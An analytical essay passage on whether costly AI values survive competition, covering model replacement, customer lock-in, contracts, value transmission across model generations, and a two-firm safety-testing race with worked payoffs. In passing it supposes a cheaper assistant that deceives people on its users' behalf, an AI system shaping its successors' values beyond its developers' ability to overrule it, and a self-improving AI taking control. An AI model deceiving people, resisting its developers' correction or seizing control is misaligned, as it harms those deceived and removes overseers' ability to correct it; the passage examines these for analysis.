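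A personal assistant might use a tenth more computation to avoid deceiving the people it contacts for its users. The company could replace its model with a cheaper one that deceives those people when this helps the users. The users would lose nothing, since their email connections, stored preferences and habits would all carry over. Their attachment to the assistant would therefore not protect the people the new model deceives.

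Customer lock-in would help preserve a model's values if customers relied on behaviour that came from those values. For example, a hospital might build its approval process around a model that stops and asks whenever an instruction could harm someone. Switching to a model without that habit would force the hospital to redesign the process. To the extent that the hospital would pay for the habit, though, it is a benefit, not an overhead. The developer might also be able to train a cheaper model that asks the same questions but lacks the original model's concern for patients.

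The values might also survive if replacing the model cost more than keeping it. Suppose the values cost a company $20 million a year, and a suitable replacement would cost $50 million to train and test. If the company planned to use the current model for one more year, it would not replace the model early just to save the $20 million. But once the company is training a new model anyway, it may be able to drop the values at little extra cost. Companies that frequently release models have many chances to do this.

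Contracts and ownership could prevent such changes. A customer might insist on a particular version of a model, or a company's founding documents might require its models to follow certain principles. If a law requires every competitor to follow the same principles, rivals can no longer avoid the cost. If a model's weights are published, users can keep running it after the developer has moved to something else. That would preserve the model's values in the copies they run, though not in the developer's later products.

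A system that controls its successors could keep costly values even if no customer cared about them, but it would have to pass them on accurately. If each new generation has a 90 percent chance of keeping a value, the value has only a 35 percent chance of surviving ten generations. At 99 percent per generation, the chance is 90 percent. The tests needed to achieve that accuracy might add a lot to the system's overhead.

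AI systems already do much of the work of developing new models, so they may have some influence over how those models turn out. But companies still decide what to train and release. A system that its developers could not overrule would be better at preserving its values, whether good or bad.

### The race before protection begins

The prospect of a protected position can hurt a careful company before it has one. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can release an AI technology immediately or test it and release it in a second period. A firm that releases an unsafe technology must pay for part of the harm and withdraw the product. If only one firm releases early and its technology proves safe, it keeps more than half of the market when the other firm enters. Choi and colleagues attribute this advantage to user data, AI that speeds up research,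 switching costs and the rising cost of advanced models.

In the simplest case, testing detects every unsafe technology. Suppose a safe one earns $100 million per period for a firm with the whole market, an unsafe one costs it $450 million, and each firm's technology has a 20 percent chance of being unsafe. An untested release then loses $10 million on average in the first period:

0.8 × $100 million − 0.2 × $450 million = −$10 million.

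The firms would earn the most in total if both waited. But a firm that releases early can gain a larger share of the later market. With equal weight on both periods, the expected gain from getting in first is

chance that both technologies are safe × (first mover's share − ½) × $100 million.

If the two technologies have similar faults, they are more likely to be safe together. Suppose the chance that both are safe is 72 percent and the first mover keeps 70 percent of the market. A firm's expected profit, in millions of dollars, is then:

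| | Rival tests first | Rival releases immediately |
|---|---|---|
| Firm tests first | 44.0 | 29.6 |
| Firm releases immediately | 48.4 | 39.0 |

A firm earns more by releasing immediately, whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore release immediately and earn $39 million each, although each would have earned $44 million if both had tested first. The delay for testing is a kind of overhead, and a firm that accepts it earns much less than a rival that doesn't. The firm that tests may also enter the second period with only 30 percent of the market.

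The outcome depends on how much protection the first mover gets. If its later share is only 55 percent, both firms do best to test. At 60 percent, each does best to copy what it expects the other to do, so both might test or both might rush. Choi and colleagues call it a race driven by "fear of missing out" when both rush. Stronger increasing returns would make the early position safer for whoever holds it but harder for a careful firm to reach.

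Higher liability can counteract this. In the example with a 70 percent share, if an unsafe release cost a firm more than $544 million instead of $450 million, each firm would do best to test whatever its rival did.

A first-mover advantage doesn't always cause a race. If tests are unreliable and the two technologies have the same faults, a firm may wait for its rival to release first and reveal any danger. Choi and colleagues find that fewer firms may then enter early than would be best even for the firms themselves. The first-mover advantage in the model is also assumed rather than measured. The rapid turnover of leading AI models on OpenRouter suggests that the advantage is small for simple jobs, which gives firms less reason to rush out AI for them. The advantage may be larger for personal agents or for AI that speeds up its developer's research.

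In the race, values that delay a release are a bigger disadvantage than values that make a system expensive to run. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo 2020) separates how well an AI performs, how much it costs and how soon it is ready. If the first sufficiently capable AI could improve itself very rapidly and take control, a system twice as capable and half as expensive would still lose if it arrived 100 days late. If AI took over the economy gradually over several decades, those 100 days would hardly matter, but small differences in cost and performance would have time to decide the outcome.

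An AI that is ready on time but expensive to run would therefore do best in a short contest, while one that needs months of extra preparation but costs no more to run afterwards would do best in a long one. Kokotajlo suggests that the best hope may be a contest of medium length, long enough to make AI safe but too short for competition to remove everything that costs extra.

A company could also skip the tests, win the position and adopt costly values later, when its users would tolerate the expense. But by then the companies most willing to pay for those values may have lost, and the winner would have to take on a cost it had just avoided.
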